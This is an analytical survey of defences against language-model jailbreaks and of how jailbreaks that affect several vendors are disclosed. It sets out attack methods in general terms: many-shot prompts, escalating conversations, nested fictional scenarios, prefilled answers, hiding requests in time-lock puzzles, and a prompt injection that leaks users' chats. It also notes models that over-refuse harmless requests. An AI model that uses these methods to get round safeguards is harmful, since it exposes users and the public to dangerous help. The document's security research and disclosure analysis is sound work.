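Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well this kind of training works when the vendor has seen very few attacks. They attacked GPT-4o and two small open-weight models with six known types of jailbreak, including many-shot prompts and gradually escalating conversations. A public classifier, Llama Guard 2, screened the inputs to all three models. For each type, they took one successful jailbreak, had a Llama model write 1,000 imitations with other harmful requests, and retrained the classifier on those imitations.

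The attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for variants that the classifier had not seen. These are relative reductions, so a jailbreak that used to work half the time would work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% as a variant. Peng and colleagues describe the rise in wrongly refused requests as minimal. The rise may be larger on other requests, because the harmless training and test requests came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier probably adapted to it.

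Without the imitations, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was about 12%, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used all 1,000. A simpler defence that searched for patterns in the wording did well on the original attacks but much worse on variants. These results suggest that privately sending one working example to every vendor that needs it could give them most of the training value of a large public archive.

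The experiment did not test an attacker who responds to the fix. The researchers prepared the variants in advance, for example by putting more examples into a many-shot prompt, and every variant belonged to a type the classifier had already seen. They also assumed that a vendor can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues consider rapid patching inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm. It suits cases where an attacker needs many exchanges, which give the vendor time to act. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that production systems, including Anthropic's, now use rapid patching and that attackers can corrupt its training data.

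### Training without the attack texts

Developers may not need published attacks to train newer defences. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier word. The defence rejected 96.6% of attacks when trained on plain harmful requests, handwritten jailbreaks and optimized suffixes. It rejected 96.4% when trained on only the plain requests, which any developer can write, and it wrongly refused harmless requests about as often. Both figures come from tests on known families of attack, so they are weak evidence of how the defence would do against someone trying to defeat it.

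Anthropic also relied mainly on other material. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules about weapons. The company replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a combined one, which was an existing input classifier with no special training for the new role. The combined classifier cost about 50% more to run. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities about half as often with it, though the numbers were small. The developers could therefore use an explanation of why earlier attacks had worked without training on the text of those attacks. Only a developer that controls the whole system can replace classifiers in this way.

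Many companies instead download a guard model, a classifier that its developer has already trained. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

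Young suggests that some guards may have trained on the public prompts, which would make them look better than they are. Differences between the two prompt sets could also explain part of the drop. The new prompts mostly present harmful requests as business or research tasks, a style that may be rarer in the public collections. The public set also includes about 500 harmless requests, which a guard gets right by letting them through, while the new set has only 10. The 57-point gap therefore overstates how much the guards relied on memorized prompts, but a guard that misses two thirds of new prompts is weak whatever the reason.

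The age of the training data matters as well. Piet and colleagues compared their continually retrained detector with PromptGuard, a public detector from Meta. With both set to flag 1% of harmless requests, PromptGuard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%. They also tried a method that needs no past attacks. It separates a suspected jailbreak from its request, attaches the jailbreak to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks but caught optimized suffixes that the retrained detector had not learned to recognise.

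### Open and closed test sets

For testing, researchers collect attacks into benchmarks to compare models and defences under the same conditions. *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 automated attack methods on 33 models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) added a public archive of attack texts, the models' answers and a judge's verdict on each. It covers 100 kinds of misuse and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic, to detect models that refuse too much. Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among its users within two months of the preliminary release.

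Chao and colleagues published their archive of jailbreak prompts because earlier papers had withheld theirs, which made the results impossible to repeat, and some websites that collected jailbreaks had gone offline. They first sent the prompts to leading AI companies. They also argue that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines provide most of the information the attacks obtain, and that developers can train on the archive.

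Their own results show that an archived jailbreak can quickly stop being a useful test. The most popular template from one jailbreak-sharing site worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model, but on none of those to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. The researchers think OpenAI probably blocked the template because it was popular. Llama 2 may have resisted for another reason, since it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. An automated attack that searched for effective wording on each model worked 78% of the time on the same version of GPT-4, so a developer who tested GPT-4 only with the popular template would have wrongly thought it safe.

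MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps its attack texts private. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then with eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. The rise was larger, about 21 percentage points, for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

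Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked directly. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, including errors by the automated judges, which tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Another is that the models had learned to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, whatever it asks for. In the publisher's case, an assistant like this would refuse every quiz, including one about the detective's hat. It would score well on the benchmark but be less useful and no safer against new jailbreaks.

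On the website for an earlier version, MLCommons lists the intended users as AI developers, organisations that deploy AI, security researchers, auditors and policymakers. The secrecy is meant partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to stop developers from training on the test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) supports the second reason. It rates most benchmarks poorly on how long their scores stay meaningful, and estimates that all the short-lived ones would last substantially longer if they kept more material confidential. However, it found too few long-lived benchmarks to confirm the estimate with data.

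### Attacks adapted to the defence

A test set of fixed attacks is a weak guide to a defence's robustness, even if the set is secret. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Most of these had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the researchers kept revising their attacks in response to results, they got success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

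Three of the defences were trained on existing attacks, which is the use of published jailbreaks that developers propose most often. Circuit Breakers, designed mainly against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request. MetaSecAlign, designed against prompt injection, allowed 2% of attacks from a fixed set and 96% of adapted ones. Of four filters, three let through more than 90% of adapted attacks and the fourth let through 71%. More than 500 people took part in a contest against the defences. On a selected subset of the scenarios, they collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

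The conditions were demanding for the defences because the researchers assumed a large computing budget and, in the filter tests, gave the attack program the filter's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal. They studied whether each defence could be broken, but not how much breaking it would cost an ordinary criminal. Most of the defences targeted prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

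How long a fix lasts therefore depends on who is trying to get round it. Someone who pastes a jailbreak from a forum may be blocked for months, but a person who rewords it can get through sooner. Shen and colleagues found that small edits made jailbreaks work again after OpenAI's 2023 update. Against a well-funded team that studies the defence, the fix may last only until the team finds a new attack. Peng and colleagues' 93.6% reduction is a better guide to the first two cases than to the third.

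Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with the history of image recognition, where training produced real robustness only when a program kept generating new attacks on the model as it trained. *HarmBench* applied a related approach to language models by including automated attacks in safety training, and reported the best resistance to the 2023 suffix method at the time.

For a developer, then, a program that adapts its attacks to the defence is more useful than an archive of texts that once worked. Nasr and colleagues justify publishing their methods on this ground, arguing that without strong public tests, companies would deploy defences that only appear to work. But a working program is also the easiest material for attackers to reuse, as the agents in the *Claudini* experiment did, which makes it the riskiest to publish.

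### Why a cheap filter leaves gaps

There is also a theoretical limit on what a filter can learn from published attacks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* explains that vendors often answer a new jailbreak with a filter because it is much cheaper than retraining the model. To keep costs down, the filter has to use less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can exploit this difference.

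The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which a sender can make quickly but which take everyone else a set amount of computation to solve. In the standard version, the solver squares a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. For example, if N = 77 (7 × 11), the starting number is 2 and the puzzle requires ten squarings, anyone who does not know the primes has to do all ten to reach the answer, 16. The sender knows that powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Ten squarings give 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the sender calculates 2⁴ = 16. With a very large N and millions of squarings, the sender still finishes almost at once, while a solver needs a predictable amount of time.

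Suppose an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes t steps to solve, and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. A filter that runs for far fewer than t steps cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let both through or block both. The model has more computing time, so it can solve the puzzle and follow the request.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that there are models for which every fast filter fails in this way. They do not prove this for all models, and they acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's headline is broader than the proof, but the article reports practical evidence of the same gap. A Berkeley-led group encoded forbidden requests in a simple form that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could decode but their filters could not.

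The theorem also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not fully apply to Anthropic's final classifier, which uses the model's activations. According to a companion result, filters on a model's answers can fail too, but this matters only where harm is hard to recognise. The researchers accept that a filter is easy to build when anyone can see that an answer is dangerous.

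Under this argument, a filter might block a published jailbreak for years while other routes stay open, so a vendor's statement that it has fixed a reported jailbreak is not evidence that it will block the next variation. The argument also gives a reason to expect some transfer between vendors that have nothing in common except a lightweight filter in front of a capable model. Someone who finds a jailbreak of this kind should assume that it affects more companies than the one they tested.

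### Who can act on a published attack

Large vendors of closed models gain the most from publication because they have staff who watch for new jailbreaks, and they control the service that needs changing. Smaller firms may be able to afford the retraining itself. Peng and colleagues retrained a classifier of 8 billion parameters with a single pass through 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreak examples and as many harmless ones. A company with one machine-learning engineer could probably do that.

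Smaller firms are more likely to struggle with the steps around the training. They have to notice that a jailbreak exists, check whether it works on their own product, and have enough ordinary traffic to set the classifier's threshold. A firm without the staff for this depends on its model's vendor or on a public guard, and public guards vary widely. In Young's tests, the Llama Guard models let nearly all harmless requests through but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones.

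Downloaded copies of open-weight models don't change unless the people running them install a newer version. A published jailbreak can therefore keep working on them, like the template that had stopped working on GPT-4 but still succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna. Smaller open-weight models, which attract small firms because they are cheap to run, also lost the most safety under attack in the MLCommons tests.

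A published jailbreak adds little for an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately and can remove its refusals, but an attacker who reaches the model through a company's website needs a jailbreak. The greatest risk from publication therefore falls on businesses that offer an open-weight model to the public without maintaining its safeguards, and on anyone their users might harm.

Such businesses can add a filter or repair the model themselves. *PatchBench* (2026) collects verified cases in which a particular model gave usable harmful help, so that people who hold its weights can repair it. Each case comes from one model, so a firm running a different model would first have to find out which cases apply to its own.

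### Public archives and vetted access

JailbreakBench and MLCommons made opposite choices about who can see their attacks.

| | JailbreakBench | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack texts | Public, with the models' answers | Withheld; authorised auditors and trusted researchers can get access |
| Published results | Success rate of each attack on each model | Overall grade for each model; results by type of attack or harm only as averages |
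| Use as training data | Anyone can train on it | Developers get general descriptions of the failures |
| Main weakness | A good score may reflect training on the test | Most outsiders cannot repeat the test |

Maple and colleagues treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm. They consider, among other factors, how easily a weakness transfers and whether anyone can patch it. By that reasoning, there is more reason to keep a jailbreak secret if it works on many models, including open-weight ones, than if it works on a single closed model. Advocates of publication see transfer as a reason to publish, since more developers can use the information.

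The training results favour restricted access, because developers seem to need few attack texts, and sometimes none, to block a known type of jailbreak. The case for openness is stronger in testing, where outsiders need enough detail to check a vendor's claims. Giving vetted outsiders access can meet some of that need, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender. MLCommons has so far had one member organisation review its attack implementations, and its co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A small firm with an outdated model has more to gain from access than those companies, but is less likely to know that it can ask. Companies can also exchange attack data privately, but this leaves out the same small firms.

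A developer could reach those firms by publishing a retrained guard model and keeping the attack texts private. Any firm able to run a guard could then install it without collecting examples or training anything. Attackers could also download the guard and practise against it until they found a way through, so the developer would have to keep updating it and firms would have to keep installing the updates.

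## Disclosure records of jailbreaks that affected several vendors

Peng and colleagues showed that a vendor can train a useful filter from one working example of a jailbreak, but someone has to send the vendor that example first. Few public records describe how this happens when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. The known cases can be compared by asking who found the jailbreak, which vendors it affected, who heard about it and when, what became public, and what the vendors fixed. Most accounts leave at least two of these questions unanswered, and only one gives the dates when individual vendors were notified.

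### Warnings from researchers and rival companies

Zou and colleagues, a group of academic researchers, found the 2023 suffix attack, which affected models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They sent preliminary results to those three companies and to Meta, then published the search method. The attack was public by 31 July 2023, when the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed it in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023). The researchers did not publish the dates of their private disclosures, so outsiders cannot tell how long the companies had to prepare. Other developers presumably learned of the attack from the paper or the press.

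The warning did not lead to a lasting fix, since Xu and colleagues could still use the same method to make suffixes that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Anthropic, itself a vendor, found the many-shot attack and published it in April 2024 after briefing other developers, whom it did not name. It had tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI but not Google, so a briefing limited to vendors with a demonstrated weakness would have left Google out. Kim and colleagues still found the weakness in later tests.

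Microsoft published two jailbreaks in 2024 that affected several vendors. The Taiwanese blogger chichi0513 (2026) describes both in *Day 9｜Jailbreak*. Crescendo, from April, starts with harmless questions and uses the model's own answers to move the conversation toward a forbidden subject, usually in fewer than ten exchanges. It worked on GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama. Skeleton Key, from June, persuades a model to answer with a warning label instead of refusing. Microsoft found that it affected models from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Mistral AI to varying degrees, and said it had shared the findings with other providers before publishing them.

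After finding Crescendo, Microsoft updated the safeguards on its own AI systems. Rivals' responses are harder to establish, but jailbreaks that escalate over a conversation still often worked when Palo Alto Networks tested consumer products about seven months later.

A vendor that finds a jailbreak affecting its rivals can fix its own product before it tells anyone. Rivals have only the time between being told and publication, and neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has disclosed how long that was. The vendor also has a commercial interest in publishing while it is ahead. This does not mean that either company rushed its rivals, but it is a reason to want the dates of notification and publication disclosed.

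### Seven vendors, three notification dates

The best-documented case is in CERT/CC's public notice VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). David Kuszmar found the first jailbreak, called Inception, which gets a model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it. Jacob Liddle found the other, which begins by asking a model how it should not reply. Inception worked on eight services and Liddle's jailbreak worked on seven of those, both with nearly identical wording across services. The notice describes both techniques in general terms, without the prompts.

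CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure and published the notice on 25 April 2025. The table gives the date each vendor learned of the jailbreaks and the time between that date and publication.

| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | "Not affected" by Inception |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
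| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft (for Copilot) | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

CERT/CC notified X 33 days after the first five vendors, leaving it about a third as much time as they had. Unlike the first five and Meta, X got less than the customary 30 days. CERT/CC does not explain the delay. It may have learned late that Grok was affected or struggled to find a contact.

When a coordinator reaches one vendor late, delaying publication gives that vendor's engineers more time, but customers of the other vendors wait longer to learn of the problem, and more people have to keep the secret for longer. Publishing on the original date leaves the late vendor less prepared. In this case the notice contained no prompts, so it probably helped attackers less than a working example would have. CERT/CC also rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, although it warned that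 their effect on so many services raised the risk.

CERT/CC lists DeepSeek's service among those on which both jailbreaks worked, although DeepSeek's status is "not affected" for one and "unknown" for the other, Liddle's. DeepSeek's statement, dated 27 March, concerns an example in which the model appeared to reveal its internal settings. The company concluded that the model had made those settings up, so nothing had leaked. It classed the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

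CERT/CC's account of the fixes is also hard to reconcile with its own table. CERT/CC wrote in the notice that various affected vendors provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the notice includes a statement only from DeepSeek, and every other vendor's entry reads "unknown" for both jailbreaks. Some vendors may have told CERT/CC about fixes privately without agreeing to a public statement. Even so, a business choosing between chatbots could not have used the notice to tell which ones had been fixed.

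Microsoft's missing entry raises the question of whom to notify when one company runs a service on another's model. Copilot used OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's fix might have covered it, but Microsoft ran the service and could add its own filters. The operator also matters in sockpuppeting, a jailbreak in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's answer. Kien Do, a security researcher at TrendAI Research, tested this attack, which works only if the service lets users write that part of the conversation. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service already block this, as does Anthropic for Claude 4.6, but other providers do not. Both open and closed models were vulnerable through providers that allowed it. A finder with such a jailbreak therefore has to notify the companies that host a model as well as its developer.

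### Inception after the case was closed

Kuszmar continued to work on jailbreaks and described his findings in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in July 2026. According to *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, AInauten News' summary of his article, his exploits worked on nearly all major language models. He called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research.

The Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported in *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, that the researcher and colleagues at CERT/CC's parent institute had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported these to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's IPO, he tried Inception on Claude again and found that exactly the same prompts worked. He said that even a basic blocklist would have caught them, and that Anthropic had not answered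 his reports.

This is one person's account of his own finding, and it does not give the version of Claude, the number of tries or the success rate. Even so, a single success would show that something in the process had failed, because the vendor had already received the exact prompt, and that is the easiest kind to test for.

A fix could disappear in several ways. A company might train one model to resist a jailbreak and then release a successor that never received that training. It might loosen a classifier that was blocking too many harmless requests. Or the original fix might have reduced the jailbreak's success rate without bringing it to zero. Anthropic has not publicly explained which of these, if any, applies to Inception. In each case, the remedy would be to keep every reported jailbreak in a permanent test set and run that set against each new model before release, as the detective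 publisher's engineers did when they repeated their count after every change.

CERT/CC last revised its notice on 29 April 2025, four days after publishing it, so someone who looked up Inception in late 2026 would still have read that vendors had altered their services. A notice about ordinary software can name the version that contains the fix, and customers can check which version they have. A closed model can change without its users knowing, so a statement that a vendor has fixed a jailbreak is true only for the day someone tested it.

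### One jailbreak and 23 models

In *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the August 2026 article on jailbreak disclosure with Gleave, describes his own attempt to report a jailbreak. In August 2025 he was building a system to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users. To train it, he wrote a prompt that made models generate realistic transcripts of misbehaving agents. On 9 September he realised that an attacker could repurpose the prompt, and within two to three hours he had a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. About three days later he had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models he tried.

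Barton-Cooper had planned to release the code that contained the original prompt, but he withheld it and began contacting the affected companies that month. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excluded problems with model behaviour from its reward program and directed people to an email address for safety reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He told other vendors through official channels and personal contacts, but has not published when each of them heard or how they answered.

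He later tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A model judge scored how specific and convincing the help in each answer was, and he counted only answers with the highest possible score. The table compares an older and a newer model from each of six developers, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum.

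| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 100% | Claude Sonnet 5, 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 99.4% | Muse Spark 1.1, 0.6% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, 99.4% | Kimi K3, 20.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 34.1% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 Fast, 17.3% | Grok 4.5, 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2, 98.3% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 99.4% |

The seventh developer, Z.ai, had one model in the test, which gave harmful answers to 13.4% of the requests. The single successful attack recorded against Muse Spark was probably an error by the judge. The published results included no OpenAI models, so they cannot show how that company responded.

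Barton-Cooper concludes that some developers have fixed the problem while others have kept releasing leading models without fixing it. The results support the second claim more firmly than the first. DeepSeek's newer model was as vulnerable as its older one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave harmful answers to a third of the requests. The falling rates elsewhere could be due to his reports, general improvements in safety training, or new classifiers that would have blocked the jailbreak anyway.

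SpaceXAI's reply revealed little about whether the company had fixed the jailbreak. Between September and November 2025, Grok 4 had been among the models that Barton-Cooper could jailbreak most reliably. In the later tests it gave harmful answers to 11.2% of requests, and the visible parts of its reasoning often mentioned a new marker for biological risk just before it refused. Barton-Cooper thinks the company may have fixed this particular jailbreak, but it has not confirmed that. A finder who took the automated reply as proof of inaction could therefore have been wrong, but without an answer a finder cannot know when it is safe to publish.

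A second researcher had a similar experience with the same company. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Rony Utevsky, of the security company Adversa, found a way to make Grok leak users' chats and personal information by hiding encrypted instructions in a web page. This attack is a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. Grok's developer heard about the flaw in June 2026, but Grok was still leaking data when journalists reported it in August. Researchers had also used the encryption method to get past the safety rules of Google's Gemini, so at least two vendors needed to know about it.

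Vendors may also need different fixes for the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper's prompt combined six techniques, which he removed one at a time to measure the effect of each. Without the most important one, success fell by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the jailbreak still worked on nearly half of the requests. A training set built around that technique might have protected Anthropic's model but not Google's. Removing parts also shortened the prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

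A repair can also hold in one setting and fail in another. Kimi K3 resisted every request with its reasoning set to high, and often identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt, but it gave harmful answers to a fifth of the requests with reasoning off. A vendor that confirmed its fix only with reasoning set to high would have closed the report too early.

An expert biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of Gemini's and Grok's answers about biology. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the expert judged that they contained extensive, actionable detail on subjects with a particularly high risk of misuse. This is better evidence of capability gain than most jailbreak studies offer, but it does not show what a user could have found without the models.

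Barton-Cooper eventually published the results for each model and listed the techniques in general terms. He kept the prompt private and offered the full details to affected developers and government AI safety institutes on request. He defended publishing by arguing that other researchers had already documented every technique and that the results would inform defenders and the public. He acknowledged that a ranking of vulnerable models also shows attackers which ones to try first.

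A second discovery suggests that secrecy would not have protected the vendors for long. Slightly after Barton-Cooper, the well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator independently developed a jailbreak that used the same pretence of generating training data, and it worked on GPT-5.2. This one case does not establish how often jailbreaks are rediscovered, but it is a documented example of independent rediscovery, which CERT/CC calls relatively rare in software.

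### Public posts and disputed claims

Pliny has often skipped private reporting. In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models and started a $500,000 challenge for researchers to find new risks in them. Pliny posted a jailbreak publicly instead of reporting it to OpenAI, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). The posted examples included drugs, a nerve agent and malware. Private notice would have been less useful than with a closed model, but it could still have helped companies that offered the models to the public and needed to add filters.

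Public disclosure also leads to disputes over whether a jailbreak has happened at all, and posted examples alone cannot settle them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Pliny soon claimed to have got past its safeguards by using several AI agents together. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports the company's reply that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core protections.

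In July 2026 Pliny said that he had a jailbreak that worked on all leading models and would withhold it for a disclosure period. If he is right, this is the widest transfer in any of these cases. But outsiders cannot check the claim without test results or confirmation from the vendors, and the announcement does not show which vendors he told or when. Announcing that a jailbreak exists also carries a risk, even if the method stays secret, because other skilled people learn that a search is likely to succeed.

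### Which cases become public

The exact gap between the first and last vendor notifications is known in only one case, in which CERT/CC notified X 33 days after its first notices. For Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, the available dates show only that he contacted the first companies in September 2025 and xAI in October, so the gap was between one day and about seven weeks. In the cases from 2023 and 2024, the finders named some or none of the vendors they told and gave no dates. There is not enough data to say whether 33 days is typical.

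These gaps also leave out the companies that nobody notified. CERT/CC's notice lists seven vendors, all large developers or well-known services. Thousands of businesses build products on those vendors' models, and some run downloaded copies of models from Meta, Mistral AI or DeepSeek. For them, the relevant date was 25 April or whenever they read the notice.

These cases are a biased sample because someone had to want each one to be public. Anthropic and Microsoft wrote about jailbreaks they had found themselves and could present as a service to the industry. Kuszmar and Barton-Cooper wrote about reports that had gone badly, and both were arguing for changes in how companies behave. CERT/CC had no product to defend, but it depended on vendors for information, and most of them supplied nothing it could publish.

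The public record probably omits two kinds of case. In the first, a vendor fixes a jailbreak promptly and the finder has signed a confidentiality agreement. In the second, the finder gets no answer and gives up, or never finds an address to write to. Omitting the first kind makes the record look worse than reality, while omitting the second makes it look better, and nobody knows which omission is larger. The known cases can therefore show that a particular failure happens, such as a vendor not replying or a repaired jailbreak working again, but not how often it happens.

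## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the severity scales that followed

Most people who find a jailbreak report it to a vendor or coordinator, or publish it. In June 2026 Amazon reported one to the US government, whose response led Anthropic to switch off its newest models worldwide. Whether that response was justified depended largely on how other companies' models would handle the same request. The dispute prompted two proposals for grading the severity of jailbreaks.

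### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. The table lists the events in order, in US Eastern Time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
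| 11 June, evening | Amazon called US officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received an export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access |
| 26 June | The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
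| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* relies on unnamed sources for its account of the calls and the deadline. At least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone, but could not establish when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

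The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. CNAS notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

This went badly as a disclosure. The vendors that CERT/CC told first about Inception had 50 days to respond, while Anthropic had 90 minutes and, according to its source, no details of the threat. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, that the government had given it only verbal evidence. But one official told Axios that officials had spent hours that Friday morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking said the government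 would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

### What Amazon found, and whether it mattered

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, her post on the website of her company, Luta Security, explains that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts that test whether a patch works. Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses.

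Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. She argues that defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws, and that no vendor can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic treated it as a minor bypass. The company acknowledged that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which sounds more serious than a script for testing patches.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Anthropic tested eight models on the single exploit, and all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic did not publish the prompts it sent to each model or the number of attempts.

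About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter, writing that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good at these tasks". Moussouris says her co-signers had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence about what other models can do, which many of them knew from their own work, but not about what Amazon found.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is consistent with Anthropic's tests, which compared the help Amazon had obtained with the help available elsewhere. The official was comparing the most dangerous help each model could give if its safeguards failed completely. Kahn describes Mythos as able to find several flaws and chain them into an attack without human direction, and nobody claimed that Haiku could do that.

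The official's comparison matters if a small bypass suggests that a larger one is within reach. Amazon's finding is weak evidence of that, because the request succeeded by looking like ordinary maintenance work, and a request to build a complete attack would not. Anthropic said that the technique exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos, and Moussouris's description supports this. But Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and by her own account she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Politics may also have played a part. Kahn, citing Axios, reports that an unnamed source said the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that her involvement had inflamed the dispute.

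### Two opposite conclusions from the same test

Suppose a reader gets the detective publisher's assistant to name the murderer by asking for a quiz, and the same request works on a rival's assistant. If the rival's assistant also names him when a reader simply asks, the quiz request gives readers nothing they could not already get, and the rival has no broken safeguard to repair. If it names him only in answer to the quiz request, both publishers have the same weakness and both need a warning. The fact that other models do this too is therefore reassuring in the first case and a reason for urgent action in the second.

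A tester can tell the cases apart by sending each model the harmful request twice, once plainly and once with the jailbreak.

| Plain request | Request with the jailbreak | What follows for that vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Model helps | Model helps | The help is already available, so the jailbreak adds little |
| Model refuses | Model helps | The vendor is exposed and needs the report |
| Model refuses | Model refuses | No sign of transfer, though a single failed try is weak evidence |

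Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the top row. It wrote in its 12 June statement that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. If so, the finding did not transfer in the usual sense, since those models did not refuse the requests. The fix is consistent with this reading, because Anthropic's new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. An attacker therefore lost little, while ordinary programmers had more harmless requests blocked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about overblocking when the model first came out.

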